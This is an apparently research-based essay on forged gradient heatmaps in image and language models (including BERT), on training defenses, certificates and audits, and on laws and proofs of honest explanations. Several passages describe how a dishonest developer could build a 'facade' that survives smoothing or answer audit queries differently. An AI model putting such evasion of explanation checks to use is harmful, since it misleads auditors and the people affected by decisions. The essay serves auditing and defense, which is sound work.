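For text, it isn't obvious what to project onto. Texts are isolated points, so a literal projection would set every score to zero. An analyst could instead project onto the directions from a word's embedding to the embeddings of other words, but with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, these directions will normally span the whole of a 1,024-dimensional embedding space, so the projection would remove nothing.

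Keeping only the directions toward plausible replacements, such as from "her" to "his", would remove more. But it would still rely on the slope at the starting word, which a developer can forge without changing the prediction for either word. In the first toy model, the slope in x₁ is false in every direction that changes x₁, including those that lead to real tokens. The analyst could avoid the problem by replacing the word and running the model, but that is a swap test, which doesn't need a gradient.

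### Penalizing curvature during training

A developer who wants stable scores can train the model so that its gradient turns slowly. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues did this by minimizing

ordinary loss + ζ × Σ ‖H(x)‖², summed over the training inputs x

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how each entry of the gradient changes with each entry of the input. ‖H‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Computing H exactly takes one backward pass per input entry, or 3,072 for a 32 by 32 pixel color image. They instead drew a random vector v and differentiated the dot product of v and the gradient. The squared length of the result equals ‖H‖² on average.

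They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with this penalty, softplus units and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between the heatmaps with and without the noise.

| Scoring method | Ordinary network | Network with all three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
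| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The networks reached at most 88% accuracy. Moderate weight decay raised accuracy, but a very strong curvature penalty lowered it. The test used random noise, so it measures how stable the heatmaps are under ordinary disturbances. Stability against an attacker who searches for the worst change is harder to achieve.

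Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues tested a similar penalty against such attackers. They penalized only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the curvature in the sharpest direction. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the penalty made scores more stable on nearly every measure and for all the scoring methods they tested. A rival method, which trains directly for stable Integrated Gradients, gave more stable scores but took much longer to train and reduced accuracy more.

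Both penalties act at the training inputs, but the bound on how much a gradient can change between two inputs depends on the curvature along the whole path between them. This difference hardly matters for a pixel change too small to see, but when a word is replaced, most of the path lies between embeddings, where the penalties have no direct effect. The gradient-shrinking step in the facade experiments showed that penalizing BERT's gradients is at least feasible.

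### Training on manipulated images

Adversarial training generates manipulated inputs during training and teaches the model to resist them. A direct version for importance scores would compare the gradients at an original and a manipulated input, but this requires expensive second derivatives. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, found a way to use only predictions. Their method, ATEX, starts with a trained model f and trains a new model g to minimize

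L(g(x), f(x)) + α × Σ L(g(x″), f(x′))

where L measures the difference between two predictions. To get x′, the method moves the input x a short distance along its SmoothGrad direction. To get x″, it moves x′ sideways, at a right angle to that direction. The second term teaches g to ignore the sideways move. If a function changes only along one direction near an input, its gradient has to point in that direction, so an attacker has little room to turn it.

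Tang and colleagues tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They compared it with a network that had softplus units but no such training. In their attack, they tried to lower the scores of the 50 most important pixels while changing each image by at most a set amount.

| Dataset and attack size | Rank correlation, softplus only | Rank correlation, ATEX | Accuracy with ATEX |
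|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.02 | 0.708 | 0.766 | 88.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.08 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 87.0% |
| MNIST, 0.02 | 0.842 | 0.864 | 98.8% |
| MNIST, 0.08 | 0.705 | 0.783 | 98.8% |

The benefit was greatest against large attacks. Defending against these on Fashion-MNIST cost about 1.4 points of accuracy compared with defending against small ones.

### Stability from a higher learning rate

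Mehrpanah and colleagues use ordinary training with a high learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, and add nothing to the training objective. Training with large steps can't settle at a minimum where the loss curves sharply. If the loss near its minimum is ½hw² for a single weight w, where h is the curvature, each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so w shrinks toward the minimum only if ηh is less than 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, training can settle only where the curvature is below 20.

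That argument concerns how the loss changes with the weights, while importance scores depend on how the loss changes with the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a link between the two. Their assumptions include that training has nearly converged and that the network's layers respond to the learning rate in a particular way. They describe this setting as idealized, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

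They trained ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, an image transformer, from scratch on ten ImageNet categories. They then searched for the small change to each image that changed the gradient's direction most while keeping the output similar. A sensitivity of 0 means the direction did not change, and the maximum is about 2.

| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
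|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Softplus units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training on predictions | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The high learning rate did about as well as the gradient penalty with roughly a quarter of the computation. It also raised accuracy by six points on both networks, which may mean that the learning rate for ordinary training was too low. The transformer, which is closer to a language model, was fairly stable to begin with and gained little.

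Attention scores did not benefit in the same way. In a standard transformer, a higher learning rate tends to concentrate attention on fewer parts of the input, which lets an attacker shift it further. Changing the attention mechanism solved this in some experiments, but a developer could not then reuse pretrained weights. That would be a serious drawback for text, where developers usually start from a pretrained model. Mehrpanah and colleagues left pretrained transformers to future work.

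### What a certificate guarantees

An experiment can show only that scores withstood the attacks that someone tried. A certificate is a proof that they withstand every change in a stated set. Wang and Kong provide one for scores averaged over all points within a distance r of the input. If an attacker moves the input by at most ε, the new region of averaging partly overlaps the old one, and only the parts that don't overlap can change the average. The proof gives this minimum for the cosine similarity between the old and new scores:

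T = ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + M²R²)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector of averaged scores, and M is a limit on the size of the scores before averaging. R is the volume of the parts that don't overlap, divided by the volume of one region. Cosine similarity is 1 if two sets of scores point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

The certificate works for any network and does not require retraining, so an auditor could compute it. Computing it for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took about 15 seconds per image. Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 digit images for each setting, and no attack broke the guarantee.

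The guaranteed values are low, however. With r = 3.5 and ε = 0.5, the minimum was 0.51 for an ordinary digit classifier and 0.64 for the best of the specially trained ones. On ImageNet it was only 0.30, which allows the scores to turn by about 72 degrees. One reason is that regions overlap very little in a space with many dimensions. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the two regions in this example share only about 5% of their volume. A text of 20 tokens with 768 numbers each has 15,360 dimensions, so r would have to be about 31 times ε, instead of 7 times, to keep the same overlap.

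A high cosine similarity would not guarantee that the words keep their ranking, which is what a reader cares about most. Two words with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 can swap places while the cosine similarity between the old and new scores is still 0.98.

The certificate also covers the wrong set of changes for text. It includes every embedding within ε, almost none of which belongs to a real token, and may leave out an obvious synonym whose embedding is farther away. A more natural set would be a list of acceptable rewordings. If four words in a text each have 15 acceptable synonyms, there are 65,536 versions, including the original. An auditor could score them all and find the largest change exactly. With 20 such words, there would be about 10²⁴ versions, too many to check.

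### Training on reworded medical texts

Most of this evidence comes from images. Ivankay's doctoral thesis, *Estimating and Improving the Robustness of Attributions in Text*, describes the stability of scores as extensively studied for images but neglected for text. Of the training methods tried on images, adversarial training on scores has since had a substantial test on text. Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, used three medical datasets:

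- **Drug Reviews** contains about 215,000 patient reviews of medicines, with ratings from 1 to 10.
- **Hallmarks of Cancer** contains 1,852 abstracts of research papers, with labels for the features of cancer that each one discusses.
- **MIMIC-III** contains summaries of intensive-care stays, with codes for each patient's diagnoses. They average 2,500 words.

Ivankay and colleagues attacked the scores with a search similar to TransformerExplanationAttack. For each dataset, they took the replacement words from a language model that was good at predicting missing words in that dataset, since a general model might not know the medical vocabulary.

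They compared ordinary training with two defenses. The first was adversarial training on predictions, which uses rewordings that make the model more likely to err. The second, called FAR, uses rewordings that increase

(1 − γ) × classification loss + γ × change in scores

and trains the model to reduce a similar sum on them. It measures the change in Integrated Gradients scores by cosine. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the scores before and after an attack.

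| Dataset and scoring method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training on predictions | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, Integrated Gradients | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Cancer, plain gradient | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Drug reviews, Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews, plain gradient | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| MIMIC-III, Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | not reported |
| MIMIC-III, plain gradient | 0.35 | 0.44 | not reported |

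FAR made Integrated Gradients scores much more stable on the two datasets for which Ivankay and colleagues reported them. Attention weights also became more stable, although the training did not target them. The attacked texts were about as similar in meaning to the originals under all three kinds of training, so weaker rewordings don't explain the gain. On the drug reviews, adversarial training on predictions barely improved the stability of Integrated Gradients, another case where making a model resist wrong predictions did not make its importance scores stable.

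Plain gradients look much more stable than Integrated Gradients here, but the comparison may be unfair. Captum, the software library that Ivankay and colleagues used, takes absolute values for plain gradients by default. If they kept that setting, all the scores were positive, and two unrelated sets of positive scores can easily have a cosine similarity above 0.5.

One example is a review of the antidepressant Zoloft by a patient who didn't feel "much better or happier". With ordinary training, replacing "happier" with "anything" made positive scores negative and vice versa, while the model's confidence stayed at 1.0. The cosine similarity between the old and new scores was −0.32. After FAR training, the search replaced "sexual dysfunction" with "nerve dysfunction", and the similarity was 0.79. That replacement changes the review's medical meaning, since it describes a different side effect.

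These results have three main limits. Ivankay and colleagues used the same search to produce the training texts and to test the result, and they warn that a stronger attack might still succeed. Their main results measure stability but not accuracy, so they don't show how the training affected accuracy. They also say that FAR's memory use becomes a bottleneck without powerful GPUs, which may be why they reported no FAR result for the long hospital summaries.

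Training for another purpose can also make scores stable. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) try to stop models from relying on features that people have marked as irrelevant. An older method penalizes the gradient on those features at each training input. Their method, R4, penalizes the largest such gradient it can find in a neighborhood of the input. They applied it to models as large as BERT and report 20% fewer errors than earlier methods across their experiments.

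This rules out a model whose output is flat at "her" and "his" but changes steeply between their embeddings. If the model's slope never exceeds s on the line between the two embeddings, swapping the words changes the output by at most s times the length of that line. A near-zero score for the pronoun would then mean that the pronoun doesn't matter, as long as the neighborhood reaches from one word to the other.

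### A developer who prepares for the defense

A dishonest developer can skip the stabilising training methods, but an auditor can still smooth the finished model's scores. The developer may anticipate this and design the forgery to work on smoothed scores. The facade distorted SmoothGrad's scores even without being designed to, and it would probably distort scores from softplus smoothing too, because that has a similar effect. An auditor could make smoothing harder to prepare for by choosing the amount only after receiving the model.

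Applying the training method ATEX to a merged model would probably make the false scores even harder to change, because ATEX is designed to preserve the SmoothGrad direction. An auditor might try it on a suspect model because it starts from a finished model and needs only that model's predictions and gradients.

High stability is therefore no evidence that a heatmap is accurate. In the merged sentiment classifier with the shrinking step, the first token received 91% of the plain-gradient score on average. Two heatmaps that both put 91% on the same token have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, however the other 9% is distributed. If the facade kept working on reworded texts, this model would look more stable than any of the medical classifiers despite its false heatmaps.

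## Use in practice: who relies on these scores and whether anyone has been misled

A forged heatmap does harm only if someone relies on it. In 2020, Wang and colleagues called gradient-based analysis a ubiquitous tool for studying neural language models. They worked with models such as BERT, whose weights anyone could download. But many generative models people use today are available only through a company's interface, which doesn't give outsiders access to gradients.

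### From gradients to removal

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift toward methods that do not need a model's internals, because researchers often cannot see them. The paper's tool explains the answers of OpenAI models. The user divides a prompt into segments. The tool then removes different combinations of segments, requests ten responses to each shortened prompt, and estimates each segment's effect from how often the answer changes.

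In one example, a customer didn't eat raw meat, and GPT-4o-mini declined to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. When whole sentences were scored, the two relevant sentences got high scores. After the user split those sentences into phrases, the words about the signature dish also got high scores, and a deletion-based measure of faithfulness rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

This approach takes a lot of computation. For n segments, the standard setting allows up to 2n + 2,048 shortened prompts, so a prompt with 20 segments could need 20,880 responses. The interactive version stops early to save time.

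Researchers have also moved toward measuring a word's importance by removing it in models with public weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a token's influence as the effect of removing it, and treat the gradient as an approximation that takes considerable extra computation and memory. In 2018, Feng and colleagues valued the gradient because it took less computation than deletion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use their scores to find the passages behind a model's answer and to cut unimportant text from its input, which improved answers to questions that combine several facts. A developer using scores for these purposes wants them to be accurate and has no motive to forge them.

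Researchers still use gradients. *GrAInS* (2025) steers models with Integrated Gradients, and two of the 2026 papers on scoring generative models include gradient methods. But research tools are weak evidence of whether banks, hospitals or employers rely on gradient scores for language models.

The shift toward removal happens to reduce the danger from a facade, which should barely affect scores based on predictions. But a company that controls the interface could try to manipulate these scores by recognizing prompts with missing segments and answering them differently. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that treated artificial records this way.

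### Manipulation outside the laboratory

Researchers built all the manipulated models in the experiments to test an attack. Papers that warn about dishonest companies also cite laboratory attacks as evidence that manipulation is possible. For example, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) and *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) both describe a hypothetical bank with a motive to mislead rejected applicants.

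A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that nobody uses facades. To discover one, an outsider would need access to the model's internals and a reason to compare its gradients with other tests. If ten companies used facades and each had an independent 5% chance of public exposure, there would be about a 60% chance that no case came to light. Someone who thought this scenario was 20% likely, and that otherwise no company used facades, should lower that estimate only to 13% after hearing of no cases.

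A better reason to expect gradient forgery to be rare is that companies supplying their own heatmaps have easier ways to mislead, such as picking a scoring method that gives a convenient result.

### How an omission changes people's trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a convenient explanation could win people's trust. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked them to mark which of 37 facts about defendants a model should or should not use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous jail terms and missed court dates.

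Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite. It predicted whether a defendant would flee or reoffend from race, gender and other facts, but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. The model was a list of if-then rules, so people could read it directly. In the main study, 41 students were each shown one rule list at random, either the model itself or one of three simpler lists that agreed with it on 97% to 99% of cases. Each student then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

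| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Omitted | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Explanation | Omitted | Omitted | 70% |
| Explanation | Omitted | Included | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students. The effect of omitting race and gender is probably too large to be chance, but one or two students could account for the difference between 70% and 88%. Although the instructions warned that the explanations showed only correlations, the students' written reasons also focused on race and gender.

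The explanations could match the model's predictions without mentioning race because other features in the data were correlated with it. If two columns in a table always match, a rule that uses one will perfectly reproduce a model that uses the other. An explanation can therefore agree closely with a model's predictions and still identify the wrong feature.

The study did not involve gradients or text, so we cannot use it to estimate how many people a facade would deceive. It does suggest that hiding an incriminating feature can be enough to win approval. This fits the smaller study of forged attention, where three students no longer saw any influence of gender. People may be harder to mislead when they can check a model for themselves. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the remaining six students explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated each race, and only one trusted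 it.

### The case against explanations from an opponent

Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations computed after a decision can help people with a shared goal, such as engineers debugging a model. But they argue that a bank that has to explain a rejection to a customer who might sue can choose the explanation that suits it best. The bank can vary the scoring method, its settings, the data used for comparison and the model itself, and can justify each choice as reasonable.

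Their experiments with tables of personal data show how much these choices can change an explanation. Four scoring methods gave very different explanations of one model's prediction for the same person. In a set of German loan applications, they found more than 100 different changes per person that would have reversed the decision. In another dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, yet the SHAP explanations for a shared prediction could differ considerably between the two models.

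Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner cannot even check whether an explanation relates to the model without querying the model. An examiner who can query it should ignore the explanation and test the model's decisions directly.

Their claim that no uniquely correct explanation exists is convincing for a heatmap, which has to divide credit among all the words. But a narrower question, such as whether changing "her" to "his" would reverse a rejection, has a definite answer, which supports their advice to test the model directly.

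Explanations can still be useful to an auditor. *XAudit* (2022) studies audits that test whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, and shows that for linear classifiers a single query can be enough if the reply includes a counterfactual, meaning a changed input that gets the other label. The nearest counterfactual differs from the original input in the direction of the model's weights, so if a loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income 0.1, it changes gender nine times as much as income. This works only if the company returns the nearest counterfactual. An auditor can confirm with one more query that the changed input gets the other label, but not that no closer input does.

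An auditor with the weights can also choose the scoring method, settings and comparison data instead of leaving those choices to the bank. But the developer still chooses the model, which is the only choice a facade requires.

### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes levels of access, from sending queries to holding the weights. It also describes an intermediate arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on the developer's system but cannot copy the model. The table applies these levels to importance scores and adds the case where the developer supplies the scores.

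| Access | What an auditor can compute | What a developer could still falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Word swaps, deletions, LIME and some versions of SHAP | The answers, by recognizing the tests or using a different model |
| Queries, plus gradients supplied by the developer | The same tests, and a comparison with the supplied scores | The answers and the gradients |
| Own analysis on the developer's system | Gradients with the auditor's own settings, and further training | The model's true gradients, and which model the auditor sees |
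| Copy of the weights | All of these, without depending on the developer's computers | The model's true gradients, and whether customers get the same model |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, because the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if the developer treats the auditor's queries differently. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. They recommend giving auditors more access to the model, along with training data, code and internal documents. This could help expose forged gradients in particular, since the code for training a facade would be much easier to recognize than its effect on the weights.

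An auditor who can only submit text will find it hard to check the gradients they are given, because they have to replace whole words. If the change in the model's output doesn't match the gradient, the gradient might be false, or the model might just behave differently at points between words in its embedding space.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies a related problem mathematically. An auditor has a random sample of inputs, the model's decisions on them and the company's explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat each explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within a small region around one input. To check the rule, the auditor needs other inputs from the same region. If the region contains one-millionth of all inputs, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including another input from it. In data with many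 dimensions, the regions are often so small that checking is practically impossible.

It can be impossible for an auditor who only receives random inputs to check a gradient supplied for a text, because a small enough region around one text contains no other text. If the auditor can write new inputs, they can test close variants of the text to see how the model treats those words, even if this cannot validate the supplied gradient.

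### What the law requires

European law does not appear to favor gradients or any other scoring method. Bordt and colleagues examined the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in an introductory passage, which is not binding in the way its articles are. Under official guidance, companies should find simple ways to convey the reasons for a decision, not necessarily give a complex account of the algorithm.

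Bordt and colleagues also studied the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. Article 13 required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output, but it did not specify what this meant technically. Bordt and colleagues concluded that it probably created no duty to explain individual decisions. Their reading of the draft does not settle what the final Act requires, because the version adopted in 2024 includes a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions in Article 86.

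If a law requires companies to explain decisions but doesn't specify the method, a company can choose the one that makes it look best. Requiring plain gradients would be no safer, since a company could comply and still use a facade. A rule could instead require tests of the decisions themselves. Casper and colleagues cite New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools as an example of mandatory testing for discrimination.

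### Proofs that a company calculated the explanation honestly

Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof for companies that want to keep their models secret. It lets a customer verify that a LIME explanation came from a particular model, without seeing the weights:

1. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights. This works like a sealed envelope: it reveals nothing about the weights, but the company cannot change them later without detection.
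2. The customer submits an input and a random number. The company combines this with a secret number that it has already committed to, and uses the result to generate LIME's altered inputs. Neither side can pick inputs that favor it.
3. The company returns a prediction, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it followed the agreed calculation but reveals nothing else about the weights.
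4. The customer checks the proof.

The company proves only that its answer is close to the best possible one, which takes less work than repeating LIME's fitting step inside the proof.

This stops the company from cheating in simple ways, such as inventing a heatmap, explaining a different model from the one that made the decision, or rerunning LIME with different settings until the result looks harmless.

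In tests on financial and census data, producing a proof for standard LIME took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and at most 23 inputs, so they contained fewer than 1,000 weights, compared with about 110 million in BERT-base. These timings are therefore a poor guide to how long proving and checking would take for a language model.

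ExpProof does not cover gradients, but computing a gradient also takes a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so a similar proof should be possible in principle. Such a proof would not expose a facade, however. If a company committed to the invented merged model, the proof would correctly confirm that the model's gradients give "The" 81% of the importance in "The plot drags", even though deleting the word hardly changes the prediction.

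A proven LIME explanation would be more useful against a facade, because LIME depends on a model's predictions rather than its gradients. But a company could commit to a classifier like the one Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME, and the proof would still be valid.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop a company from training a model to produce innocent-looking explanations. They suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof of training, which would show that the model's weights came from a stated procedure. An independent party would still have to approve that procedure, because a company could prove that it had followed a procedure designed to produce such explanations.
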